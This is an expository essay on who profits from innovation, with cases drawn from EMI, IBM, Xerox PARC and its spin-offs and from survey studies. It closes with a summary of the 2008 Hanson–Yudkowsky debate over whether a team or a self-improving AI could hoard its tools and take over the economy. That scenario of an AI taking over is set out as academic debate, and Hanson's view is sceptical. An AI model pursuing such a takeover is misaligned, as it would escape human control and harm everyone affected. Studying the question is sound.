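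EMI's failure has other good explanations besides the missing assets and weak patents that Teece blames. EMI still had the largest market share in 1976, according to JIRA's *Development of the EMI.7070 and Beyond*, but its scanner was falling behind. It moved a line of detectors across the body, turned slightly, stopped and repeated the process, so a scan took 18 seconds. GE's machine rotated continuously. If EMI lost partly because its design was outdated, that fits Teece's point about timing better than his point about sales and service. EMI also neglected the business. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* reports that EMI's medical business had no full-time head for a while, during which the company bought the Blackpool Tower and a chain of restaurants. A single case can't show which of these causes mattered most.

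It is also hard to know what EMI should have done. Teece suggests a partnership with a company like Siemens, while Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think EMI should have licensed the scanner to GE. GE might well have refused to pay much for something it could copy. But courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, so a licence was probably worth more than EMI could have known in 1972.

### The IBM PC

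IBM released its PC in 1981, years after the first personal computers. The design team had only a year, so it used standard parts and an ordinary design. Teece attributes the PC's success to complementary assets, such as the hardware and software that other companies made for it. IBM published the technical details, and it estimated that other companies were selling at least 3,000 of these products by mid-1983.

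Companies that wrote software for the IBM PC took a risk, since much of it would run on no other kind of computer. They accepted the risk because IBM's name made the PC likely to become a standard. Shops would stock it and IBM would service it. Other manufacturers were also sure to build compatible machines, which would give them a market that did not depend entirely on IBM. Teece called IBM's reputation perhaps its greatest cospecialized asset.

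Compatible machines were already taking sales from IBM when Teece wrote, but he thought IBM's return must still have been attractive. His theory gives a reason to expect trouble for IBM later. The only important software IBM wrote for itself was a small program that controlled the hardware, which Teece described as relatively straightforward to write. Once other manufacturers had an equivalent, they could sell machines that ran the same programs as IBM's. Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system were much harder to replace.

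### Dividing a profit of 100

Teece did not put numbers on the bargaining between an inventor and an asset owner, so the following example is illustrative and not his. It uses a common rule from bargaining theory, in which each side gets what it could earn without the other, and they split the remainder equally.

Suppose that the two can earn a joint profit of 100. If the inventor could earn *a* alone and the owner could earn *b* alone, then

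Inventor's profit = a + (100 − a − b) / 2

Suppose an invention is easy to copy. The owner of the factories and sales force could earn 70 from its own version, and the inventor, who has neither, could earn 10. If they work together, they earn 20 more in total than they could apart. They split that extra 20 equally, so the inventor ends up with 20 and the owner with 80.

If a patent instead makes copying impossible, the owner earns nothing without the inventor, so the remainder is 90. The inventor gets 10 + 45 = 55, and the owner gets 45. The inventor's profit has nearly tripled, although the invention and the factories are the same. The owner still gets a large part because the inventor can't do much without the factories. Winter makes the same point in general terms, arguing that a patent lets its holder veto the deal but doesn't entitle the holder to the whole gain.

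The formula also shows why an inventor might build a small factory. In the easy-to-copy case, if the factory raises what the inventor could earn alone from 10 to 20, the inventor's profit from the deal rises from 20 to 25, even if the owner's factories do most of the manufacturing.

Now suppose that ten companies, instead of one, have equally good factories with capacity to spare. With a strong patent, the inventor can make them compete for the work. Any company that turns it down earns nothing from the invention, so if one asks for 10, another will offer to do it for 5. The inventor keeps nearly all of the 100.

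More owners don't help if the invention is easy to copy. All ten companies make their own version, and they cut prices until there is hardly any profit left to divide. Customers get most of the gain. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel have real examples of all four outcomes, which fit the invented numbers quite well:

| | One owner of a specialized asset | Many owners of the same asset |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | Inventor gets 20, as with EMI's scanner | Customers gain most, as with simple toys |
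| Impossible to copy | Inventor gets 55, as when biotechnology firms share profits with drug companies | Inventor gets nearly 100, as with chip designers that hire outside factories |

The equal split is only a convention. An inventor who is running out of money may accept much less than half of the remainder. Winter warns that the actual amounts are hard to predict even with formal theory.

### Laser printing, Ethernet and the graphical interface

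The theory fits PARC's inventions reasonably well, provided that large and small laser printers count as separate cases:

| Invention | How hard it was to copy | State of the design | Assets it needed | Did Xerox have them? | Who profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laser printers | Fairly hard | Close to Xerox's existing copiers | Copier factories, technicians, direct sales | Yes | Xerox |
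| Desktop laser printers | Easier, since Canon sold its engine to other firms | Built around Canon's cartridge | Cheap engines, dealers, page-description software | Partly | Canon, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, Adobe |
| Ethernet | Easy, because Xerox chose to license it cheaply | Unsettled until the 1980s | Chips, cards, independent resellers | Mostly not | 3Com, then Intel and Cisco, and customers |
| Graphical interface | Easy: copyright did not protect its main ideas | Unsettled until the Macintosh and Windows | Other companies' programs, cheap computers, shops | No | Microsoft and Intel, and to a lesser extent Apple |

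The theory fits large laser printers most clearly. IBM developed a laser printer at about the same time as Xerox, but few companies could have manufactured and serviced a machine like the Xerox 9700.

Ethernet is a less straightforward case because Xerox deliberately gave up most of its legal protection. Winter observes that an innovator who tries to keep a large share of the gain may reduce the total, as a high royalty on Ethernet could have done. Xerox hoped to sell computers and printers with the network. In Teece's terms, these were complementary assets that Xerox already owned or was building, but its Star computer sold badly.

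The graphical interface is the hardest case for Teece's theory. Teece lists Xerox among the innovators who lost to followers, but Xerox was rich, unlike the small inventor who can't afford a factory. It had one of the best sales forces in American business and had even bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems. By Teece's sequence, Xerox should have been able to own whatever the Star needed.

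The theory can explain the Star's failure only if Xerox's assets, however valuable for other products, were wrong for this one. Arguably they were. Xerox's direct sales force suited the 9700 but not a computer that a manager might buy in a shop. Xerox also attracted far fewer outside software companies than IBM did.

This explanation is a little too easy to apply in hindsight, though, because a losing company always lacks something the winner had, and that thing can be called a complementary asset. A fair test has to identify the important assets before the outcome is known, preferably for many products.

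The Star may also have failed for reasons outside the theory. Teece (2018) acknowledges in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that in his original article he assumed a commercially viable product and avoided the question of why so many inventions never become one. The Star was expensive and slow, so it would probably have struggled even if nobody had copied it.

Teece also advised companies to aim their research at inventions that suit the assets they already have. If Xerox had followed this advice strictly, it would have funded the laser printer and not the Alto. But Starkweather's manager at the copier laboratory had told him to stop working on the laser printer, and it got its chance because PARC's computer designers needed one.

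### Bottlenecks that move and inventions with many uses

The 1986 theory deals with one invention in one product. In 2006, Teece revised it to cover products that contain many companies' inventions and products that become more useful as more people adopt them. In such products, the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits everything else, may be another company's technology rather than a factory or a sales force.

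In 2018 Teece added that bottlenecks can move. A faster mobile network, for example, may raise the profits of companies that sell video while forcing the network's owner to spend more on equipment. He cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the mobile industry took in about $3.3 trillion in 2014. Suppliers of the core communications technology received $40 billion of this, or just over 1%, while network operators received about $1 trillion. These figures are revenue, and Teece admits that it is harder to find out who made the profit.

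The larger change in the 2018 version concerns what Teece calls enabling technologies, which keep improving and which companies in many industries can build on. He puts lasers and artificial intelligence in this group or above it. Teece argues that the inventor of such a technology usually keeps an even smaller part of the gain than the inventor of an ordinary product.

His best example is float glass, which the British company Pilkington introduced in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut the cost of making high-quality flat glass by about 75%. Pilkington had strong patents, so the original theory would predict a large reward, but it licensed the process for just 6% of the licensees' revenue. Suppose a licensee could make a sheet for $25 that used to cost $100, and sold it for $50. The royalty would be $3, which is 4% of the $75 saving. The licensee would keep $22, and its customers would save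 the other $50. Pilkington accepted such terms because it was a family company that could not build glassworks all over the world by itself.

*Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021), which Teece co-wrote, describes two further drawbacks of serving many markets. A more adaptable technology is more expensive to design and tends to suit each use less well than a specialised rival. A laser made for both industrial drilling and skin treatment, for instance, will probably not be the best at either. Patents are also less effective, because the inventor has to foresee the uses when applying and then watch for infringement in industries they may know nothing about.

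Some more invented numbers show how these costs add up. A specialised invention is worth 100 to the one industry that uses it, and its inventor keeps half, or 50. A more general version is worth only 60 in each of four industries. Its inventor keeps 50% in the industry it knows best, then 30%, 20% and 10% in the others:

60 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 66

The general version creates a total value of 240 and earns its inventor 66, or 27.5%. If it costs 20 more to design, the inventor is left with 46 and would have earned more from the specialised version, although everyone else would have been much worse off.

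Echelon, a Silicon Valley company, had this kind of difficulty with LonWorks, a networking system for automatic controls that it launched in 1990. Companies used LonWorks in tens of millions of devices in buildings, factories, homes and transport, but Echelon lacked the sales channels and specialist knowledge to serve so many industries. It sold itself in 2018 for $45 million. Gambardella and colleagues also find some support for the argument in survey data on 7,290 inventions. Strong legal protection was associated with more licensing and selling of specialised technologies but had no clear effect for general ones.

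Teece concludes that private companies will almost certainly invest too little in enabling technologies and that governments should help. The direction of this argument is plausible, but a small share of the gains does not by itself prevent an invention. According to Winter, an inventor goes ahead if its share of the total gain is larger than its costs. Two per cent of a $10 billion gain is $200 million, which would pay for a lot of research.

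AT&T licensed the transistor widely and for almost no royalties, partly because it was a regulated monopoly with limited freedom to enter other businesses. It was also a huge buyer of telephone equipment, and Teece suggests that it expected competition among its licensees to make that equipment cheaper. Most of what the transistor earned outside telecommunications went to other companies, but AT&T still had a good reason to pay for the research.

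## Testing the theory, 1981–2023: Xerox's spin-off companies and studies across industries

Teece's theory accounts for most of what happened to PARC's inventions, but other writers have explained the same events differently, and Xerox is only one company. For more evidence, Henry Chesbrough studied the companies that researchers left Xerox to found, which all started with technology from the same laboratories. Other economists surveyed whole industries to find out how quickly rivals copy new products, how companies protect them and how much of the gain innovators keep.

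### Other explanations for Xerox's record

*Fumbling the Future* (1988), by the consultants Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, is the best-known case against Xerox's managers. It argues that they understood copiers and budgets but not computers. Xerox's decisions in the late 1970s partly support this. The company turned down a mass-produced Alto in 1976, and the next year a new division in Dallas brought out a stand-alone word processor instead. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that resistance from corporate executives delayed products based on PARC's networks and workstations. Xerox's first office system, in 1979, used Ethernet only to connect word processors and printers.

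But these managers had paid for PARC throughout the 1970s, and they chose Starkweather's laser printer once they had seen it work. They also had urgent problems elsewhere. David Kearns, who became chief executive in 1982, later wrote that if nothing had changed, Xerox would have had to hold a fire sale and close by 1990. Managers who are fighting for their main business may neglect a new one even if they understand it well.

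Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox's managers judged every technology by whether it could earn money as copiers did. This would explain why the same managers succeeded with the laser printer but failed with other technologies, such as the personal computer. According to strategy+business, Xerox later conceded that the technologies closest to its core business generally got the attention and the money.

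The two explanations lead to different predictions about the experts who left PARC. If the problem was ignorance of computers, they should have done well, but if it was Xerox's way of doing business, those who kept doing business that way should have failed.

Some people doubt that Xerox failed to profit from PARC. A research laboratory expects most of its projects to earn nothing, and one large success can pay for the rest. By that standard, PARC did well, since the laser printer probably repaid the cost of the laboratory's first decade.

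Repaying the cost is a low standard, though, because shareholders also care about what the company could have earned with better decisions. A minority stake in the companies that used PARC's ideas is a realistic comparison, since Xerox would probably never have built a business like 3Com's itself. In June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion and Adobe at more than $15 billion. If Xerox had kept 20% of each, its shares would have been worth about $6.4 billion, roughly half the value of Xerox itself. The real loss was smaller, because share prices were near the top of a boom and later investors would have diluted Xerox's stake, but it was still large compared with what PARC had cost.

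### The 35 spin-off companies

Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, analysed 35 companies that came out of Xerox's laboratories between 1979 and 1998. To count, a company had to meet three conditions:

1. A Xerox research centre had worked on its technology for at least a year.
2. At least one Xerox researcher left with the technology to work for the company.
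3. The company was a new legal entity, separate from Xerox.

These rules make it possible to follow each technology's later performance, but they leave out researchers who joined established companies, such as Larry Tesler, who went to Apple, and Charles Simonyi, who went to Microsoft. The sample therefore misses much of how the graphical interface reached the mass market.

Xerox's policy on spin-offs changed over the period. At first it more or less let people leave, and it allowed the founders of one company, SynOptics, to take much of their laboratory equipment and pay for it later. In 1989 Xerox set up an internal venture capital fund. After 1996 it kept only the new companies that suited its strategy.

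Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe six of the 35 spin-offs in detail. Two, 3Com and Adobe, first planned to sell through their own sales forces and succeeded after dropping that plan. The other four are less famous but provide better evidence about the competing explanations.

David Liddle, who had run Xerox's side of the Ethernet alliance, founded Metaphor with Donald Massaro in 1982. In most large companies, a manager who wanted an unusual figure from the corporate database had to ask a programmer to write a report. Metaphor's software let managers build these queries themselves with a graphical interface. The company sold the software only as part of a complete system, on its own hardware and through its own sales force. Metaphor used up a great deal of venture capital, and IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in.

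Liddle understood computers, so Metaphor fits the prediction from Xerox's business model. John Warnock of Adobe told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that Metaphor "took the Xerox business model with them". Liddle disagreed. He said there were no standards to build on in 1982, no packaged software existed for the purpose, and only a knowledgeable sales force could have sold such a product.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom reply that Adobe started at about the same time, also without standards, and also planned to build everything itself. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, because Adobe changed its plan in response to Steve Jobs's offers, which were a kind of luck that is hard to plan for.

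Xerox set up LiveWorks in 1992 to sell an electronic whiteboard. Whatever one group wrote on its board also appeared on a board in another office. PARC's researchers had used it to work with colleagues elsewhere in Xerox, and LiveWorks's first customers were other parts of Xerox. A Xerox technologist ran the business, the whiteboard was expensive to manufacture, and Xerox's sales force had little success selling it. Mark Myers, then Xerox's chief technical officer, recalled that the company had expected to work out the business side after reaching the market. Annual revenue peaked at a little over $14 million. Xerox closed LiveWorks in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars. Nobody had seriously explored licensing the whiteboard to other manufacturers until near the end.

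Chesbrough and Rosenbloom blame the business model and think the technology was as promising as the others. They cite the excitement of people who saw the whiteboards. But people can be excited by a demonstration without wanting to buy the machine, so it is also possible that few offices needed one enough to pay a price that would have covered its cost.

Andy Ludwick and Ron Schmidt left PARC in 1985 to start **SynOptics**, which would run Ethernet over optical fibre. They planned to supply the cable, hardware, software and installation. They then found that Ethernet could run at high speed over the copper wire that customers had already installed for IBM's Token Ring. SynOptics therefore didn't need new cable or a large installation business, and it sold software and add-on boards through independent resellers. Xerox managers would have had little reason to promote a product used mainly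 to speed up IBM customers' networks.

**Documentum.** Xerox's venture fund invited Howard Shao and John Newton to spend six months at PARC looking for something to commercialise. They also visited customers, such as drug companies that had to assemble huge reports on clinical trials for American regulators. PARC already had software for managing documents, but it ran on special hardware that didn't work with the customers' equipment. Shao and Newton discarded the code and rewrote the program for standard machines. Documentum, founded in January 1990, went public in 1996 and ended its first day of trading worth $323 million. Xerox still owned more than 30%, worth at least $97 million.

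Documentum also sold much of its software through Xerox's sales force at first, because that sales force already visited the customers Documentum wanted, which were large companies with a lot of paper to manage. This is evidence against a simple rule that spin-offs should avoid everything about Xerox. Teece's theory explains it more easily than Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's, because the same complementary asset can suit one product and not another.

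Documentum can also be roughly compared with a division inside Xerox. About a year after Documentum started, Xerox formed XSoft to sell document software in the same market. XSoft had the same parent and access to the same laboratory, but it earned far less, and by 1995 it had sold off many of its businesses.

### What the spin-offs can show

Of the six companies, four changed how they planned to make money and prospered, while two kept something close to Xerox's model and failed. If the two failures had occurred at random, the chance that they would be exactly the two companies closest to Xerox's model would have been 1 in 15, or about 7%, since there are 15 ways to pick two companies out of six.

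Even this overstates the evidence, because Chesbrough and Rosenbloom picked the companies to illustrate their idea. They knew how each had turned out and wanted some that had created a lot of value. They warn that people usually judge a business model by whether the company succeeded, which makes it easy to argue in a circle. They also say that some spin-offs tried new models and failed anyway, but don't say how many. If there were many, changing the business model may not have raised the odds of success very much.

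The six cases are more useful as counterexamples. Metaphor shows that understanding the technology was not enough, and Documentum shows that a company could succeed with Xerox as a major shareholder and seller.

Chesbrough compared all 35 companies statistically and found that they did better financially when venture capitalists held a larger share of their board seats, and worse when a Xerox insider was chief executive. Companies also tended to perform worse when Xerox's initial stake was larger, though he attributes this to how Xerox managed its spin-offs rather than to the shareholding itself. In interviews, people from the spin-offs suggested that these differences arose because Xerox's practices led them to look for customers near its existing business, while outside investors pushed them to look more widely.

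The companies with outside investors may also have done better simply because they were better from the start, since venture capitalists try to invest in the most promising companies. Thirty-five companies from one parent are too few to rule this out, especially as a handful of them accounted for most of the money.

A broader study suggests that Xerox may also have been unusual. In *Entrepreneurial Spawning*, Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein (2003) compared two explanations for why employees leave public companies to found start-ups backed by venture capital. In the first, modeled on Xerox, a large bureaucracy refuses to fund good ideas, so the people who have them leave. In the second, modeled on Fairchild, the chip company whose former employees founded Intel, people leave because they have learned how start-ups work and have met investors. Data on start-ups founded between 1986 and 1999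 fit the Fairchild explanation better, because the companies that produced the most start-ups were in Silicon Valley and Massachusetts and had once been backed by venture capital themselves.

Xerox's executives took the criticism seriously. Tech Monitor reports that Kearns walked into Robert Adams's office with a copy of *Fumbling the Future* and said he didn't want that to happen again. Adams, who had earlier refused to publish Interpress, got $30 million to start Xerox Technology Ventures, the fund that backed Documentum.

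The economist Josh Lerner estimated that the fund returned about $219 million to Xerox after its managers took their share, assuming the fund sold its stock in two of its companies on their first day of trading. Adams claimed $300 million. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the original capital. Xerox nevertheless folded the fund into a new organisation in 1996. According to strategy+business, the fund had done little to bring Xerox's internal research to market.

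### How cheaply and quickly rivals copy

Teece's argument that imitators often take an inventor's profit assumes that imitation is usually cheap and fast. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first measurements of its cost and speed in 1981. They asked companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. For each, they compared the cost of developing and launching a legal imitation, including any factory and marketing costs, with the innovator's cost. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovators provided estimates for the other 14.

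Mansfield later summarised the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, so copying was more expensive than is usually assumed. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For one product in seven, it cost as much or more, often because the innovator had practical knowledge that did not appear in any patent.

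Patents raised the cost of copying the median patented product by only 11%. The increase was about 30% for drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. Rivals had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

An imitator doesn't have to find out whether customers want the product, and that may be worth more than the 35% it saves on development. Mansfield also found that innovators kept launching products they knew others could copy. Sometimes a well-known brand or another barrier discouraged imitators, but more often the innovators expected to make enough money before many competitors arrived.

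### How companies protect new products

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) collected answers from 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing. The managers rated six ways of protecting an innovation's competitive advantage, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They were more willing to take part because they answered for their industry as a whole and did not have to reveal their own company's practices.

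| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Learning quickly from production | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 |

For new products, managers ranked sales and service above everything else. Levin and colleagues note that this agrees with Teece's emphasis on complementary assets. Secrecy works better for processes than for products, because a company can hide a production method inside its factory but must let customers see what it sells.

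Of the 18 industries with the most responses, drugs was the only one where patents were the strongest method for products, with a score of 6.5. A drug company can show that a rival's molecule is identical to its own, but an electronics company has to argue that parts of two complicated machines do the same work in much the same way. Most managers in the survey said rivals could legally invent around patents, the most serious limitation they reported.

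The scores for individual industries are relevant to the cases Teece used. Product patents scored 3.4 for computers and 3.6 for communications equipment, so PARC was working in industries where patents were weaker than average. Medical instruments scored 4.7, slightly above average, which suggests that EMI's patents on the CT scanner were not unusually weak for American manufacturing.

The managers also estimated how long a competitor would need to copy an innovation and significantly affect the market. For a major patented product, the typical estimate was under three years in 72 of 129 industries. GE needed about four years to answer EMI's scanner, so EMI had a longer head start than innovators in most industries could expect. This makes it less plausible that EMI lost mainly because its machine was easy to copy, and more plausible that its weak service and manufacturing and its slow second-generation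 machine helped cause its loss.

For an ordinary unpatented product, the typical estimate of the innovator's head start was a year or less in 85 of the 129 industries. A head start that short would be of little use to a company that needs three years to build a sales force.

The survey measures the opinions of managers, who may use the seven-point scale quite differently from one another. Answers also varied a lot within industries. The sample included only companies with publicly traded shares, which usually already have sales forces. A start-up doesn't, and its patents may be the most valuable thing it owns. The results are therefore good evidence that large companies rely on complementary assets, but weaker evidence about what small inventors should do.

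Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh repeated the exercise with a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories, published in 2000. They asked what percentage of innovations each method had effectively protected, which is easier to interpret than a seven-point scale, and added manufacturing to the list of methods. For new products, the average answers were 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy, 46% for manufacturing, 43% for sales and service, and 35% for patents.

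Patents again did poorly, but secrecy was now almost as popular as being first. Competition Policy International notes that companies in the later study worried that their patent applications would reveal useful information and that rivals would invent around their patents. Many companies patented heavily anyway. A patent can block a rival's next product or give its owner something to trade when another company threatens to sue.

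Neither survey directly tests Teece's main claim, because both cover what protects an innovation rather than who eventually made money from it. Researchers have to follow companies over time to test that claim.

### Pioneers, latecomers and typesetters

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis argued in 1993 that many earlier studies had greatly overstated how often the first company in a market keeps a large share of it. Those studies relied on surveys of companies that were still in business, so they missed pioneers that had failed. The surviving companies could also describe themselves as pioneers when they were early followers.

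Golder and Tellis used old newspapers, magazines and trade reports to find out who had been first in 50 product categories, covering about 500 brands. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was about 10%. The companies that led their markets early in the growth phase had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and they were much more successful in the long run.

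This fits Teece's warning about entering an industry before it has settled on a dominant design. But the figures don't show why the later companies won. They may have had better factories and sales channels, or a better product at a lower price. Some pioneers were tiny companies that would have failed in any business.

Mary Tripsas's 1997 history of typesetting comes closer to isolating the effect of complementary assets. Typesetting machines produce the text that printers reproduce in books and newspapers. Between 1886 and 1990, the industry changed technology completely several times. Early machines cast type from molten metal. Later ones projected letters onto photographic material, then drew them with a cathode ray tube, and finally used a laser. A company skilled at casting metal knew little that was useful about lasers, so new entrants should have replaced the established companies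 each time.

Tripsas credits much of the established typesetting companies' survival to their typefaces. Publishers wanted to keep the typefaces they already used, and companies such as Linotype owned the rights and original drawings. The established companies' first machines in a new technology were often worse than the newcomers', but customers bought them to get those typefaces. In Teece's terms, the typefaces were a specialized asset that kept its value when the technology changed.

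This is better evidence than a single success or failure because the same industry went through repeated technological changes. The established companies had factories, sales forces and typefaces, and Tripsas could see which of these still mattered after each change. Much of their manufacturing skill became useless, but their typefaces remained valuable. The evidence still comes from only one industry, in which customers were unusually attached to particular typefaces. Adobe eventually reduced the established companies' advantage by licensing well-known typefaces and making them work on any PostScript printer.

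### How much of the gain innovators keep

Mansfield and his colleagues also estimated the returns from 17 innovations, most of which were routine improvements rather than breakthroughs. For each one they calculated the private rate of return, which is what the innovator earned on its investment, and the social rate of return, which includes the gains to everyone else. To find the social gain, they added the value of the resources saved to the value of any extra output that customers bought at the lower price, and adjusted for losses on the products that the innovation displaced. Two firms then repeated the work for the National Science Foundation with 20 innovations each.

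| Study | Innovations | Median private return | Median social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and others (1977) | 17 | 25% | 56% |
| Nathan Associates (1978) | 20 | 36% | 70% |
| Foster Associates (1978) | 20 | 24% | 99% |

In all three studies, society gained far more than the innovator, although the innovator still earned a good return. Mansfield cautions that each study has important problems and that his own 17 innovations were not a random sample, but he thinks it remarkable that they agree so well.

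In a 2004 paper, William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation between 1948 and 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), a revised version of the paper, adds estimates for major industries and again concludes that innovators keep only a tiny part of the gain.

Nordhaus couldn't add up the gains from every innovation, so he worked from national statistics on productivity, prices and profits. Suppose that better methods cut the cost of production by 2% in a year. If companies passed the whole saving on to customers, prices would fall by 2% relative to wages and other costs. If prices fall by only 1.8%, companies have kept a tenth of the saving:

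Share kept at first = 1 − (fall in prices / fall in costs) = 1 − (1.8 / 2.0) = 10%

That share then shrinks as competitors catch up, while customers go on benefiting from the cheaper product. Imagine an innovation that saves $100 a year for 25 years. The innovator keeps $10 in the first year, and competition cuts this by 20% every year after that. The innovator's total is

10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … ≈ $50

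and the total saving is 25 × $100 = $2,500, so the innovator has kept 2%. (These numbers are invented. If money in later years counts for less, at a discount of 5% a year, the share comes to about 2.8%.) An innovator can therefore start with a fairly large part of the gain and still end up with very little of it over the life of the innovation.

This also explains how Nordhaus's 2% can be consistent with Mansfield's healthy private returns. A rate of return gives little weight to the distant future. At a rate of 56% a year, a dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth about a seventieth of a cent today. Mansfield's figures therefore mostly reflect an innovation's early years, when the innovator still has a good part of the gain. Nordhaus also includes the later years, when nearly all of the gain goes to customers.

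The estimate depends on several weak assumptions. Nordhaus treats productivity growth as the gain from innovation, but some of that growth came from university research, better education, new roads and inventions from abroad. No American company could have charged for most of this, so including it makes innovators look worse at capturing value than they were. But official statistics also miss much of the benefit of entirely new products, and counting it would make the innovators' share even smaller.

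Profits are an even bigger difficulty. To find the profit from innovation, Nordhaus has to subtract the ordinary return that companies would earn on their buildings and equipment anyway, and a small error in that return has a big effect on the result. Suppose companies earn 6% on their capital. If the ordinary return is 5.8%, innovation brings in 0.2 points, but if it is 5.5%, innovation brings in 0.5 points, two and a half times as much. Some of the gain also goes to inventors and founders as salaries, which don't appear in profits.

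His data end in 2001, before Google and Apple became some of the most profitable companies in history, so the average may have risen. An average of 2% is also a poor guide to what a single company keeps. Xerox kept far more than that from the 914 copier and probably far less from the graphical interface.

Newer studies follow individual companies instead of the whole economy. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to separate two effects of a rival's research: it can give a company useful ideas, especially if both patent in the same fields, and it can take away customers if both sell in the same markets. They estimated the social return on research at about 55% and the private return at about 21%. Bloom and Van Reenen, with Brian Lucking, extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap, with the social return roughly four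 times the private return.

These results are closer to Mansfield's than to Nordhaus's, as one would expect from studies that also measure rates of return. Estimates of the innovator's share vary by method, but all of them show that other people get most of the gain.

### PARC and Xerox since 2000

In 2002 Xerox turned PARC into a wholly owned subsidiary that had to cover its own costs. According to Management Innovation eXchange, PARC first planned to license its large collection of patents and fund new research from the royalties. This failed, mainly because income from patent licences was so unpredictable. There was some reason to expect trouble, because the research managers surveyed had rated patents even lower as a source of royalties than as protection against copying.

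PARC then began doing research for other companies. After ten years of this work, *PARC*, an article on Xerox's blog, said the best projects were those that PARC developed with a client whose plans it knew. Clients could use PARC's expertise in fields where Xerox had no business. In effect, PARC was looking for partners with the factories and customers that it lacked.

In April 2023, Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, the non-profit institute in nearby Menlo Park where Douglas Engelbart's group had built the first mouse. Xerox said it wanted to concentrate on its main business of printing and office services, and it took a charge of about $130 million for the donation.

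That business had been shrinking for years as offices printed less. In 2019 and 2020 Xerox tried to buy HP, the much larger company that had inherited Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet, for more than $30 billion, but gave up when the pandemic began. In 2024 Xerox lost $1.3 billion on revenue of $6.2 billion, mostly because it wrote down the value of businesses it had bought earlier. In July 2025 it completed its purchase of Lexmark, formerly IBM's printer business, for $1.5 billion including debt. Lexmark is strongest in small office laser printers, the market Xerox's planners had turned down in the late 1970s.

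## The 2008 debate over Engelbart: could a team with better tools take over the economy?

Xerox's rivals could copy PARC's inventions because Xerox demonstrated, licensed or sold them. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson considered a company that would instead keep its best tools to itself, use them to build better ones, and enter the market only when it was far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built the first mouse.

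Hanson thought Engelbart's record made such a takeover very unlikely, even for a team building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute then hoped to build a self-improving AI itself, disagreed about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which they argued it out. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, local jump in an AI's abilities.)

### Engelbart's plan

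Engelbart, an electrical engineer, decided in 1951 to spend his career helping people deal with complicated and urgent problems. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart 1962), a report for the US Air Force, proposed treating a person and their tools, language, methods and training as a single system that engineers could improve. Engelbart thought native intelligence was probably not what held people back.

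Engelbart described an architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect enters a floor and some walls, looks at the building from the road above, and learns from the computer that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart wanted to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to reach the next ones, a strategy he later called bootstrapping. He therefore recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, who could use them to write better tools. He expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others.

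Engelbart's group spent the 1960s building the oN-Line System, or NLS. In December 1968 he demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In 90 minutes they saw a mouse, text editing on a screen, links between documents and a video call. The Xerox Star went on sale more than a decade later.

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Several members went to Xerox, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse, and Jeff Rulifson. NLS survived for years as a commercial product called AUGMENT. At its peak, it ran on more than 20 mainframe computers around the country, according to *Toward Augmenting the Human Intellect and Boosting our Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 1995). AUGMENT was a real business, but a tiny one compared with the personal computer industry that spread his ideas.

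### UberTool

Hanson starts from the fact that tools help people make other tools. A better text editor helps programmers write a better compiler (a program that translates their code into instructions for the processor), and the compiler helps them write the next editor. Sometimes a group of tools improves very quickly this way, but the rapid improvement usually ends. Hanson counts at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

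Hanson then imagines a firm called UberTool, which has found a promising group of such tools and plans to spend millions pushing them through a burst of improvement. It might sell some minor patents but would keep the main improvements for its own developers. Once its costs were low enough, it would enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

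Engelbart came closer than anyone else Hanson knew of to the scenario of a team taking over the economy with better tools. He saw before almost everybody that computer tools could improve one another, he knew a lot about what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the team displaced almost none of the economy, and its tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive even at improving those tools.

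Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. Hanson asks why a small AI project should be able to do without such a community if Engelbart could not.

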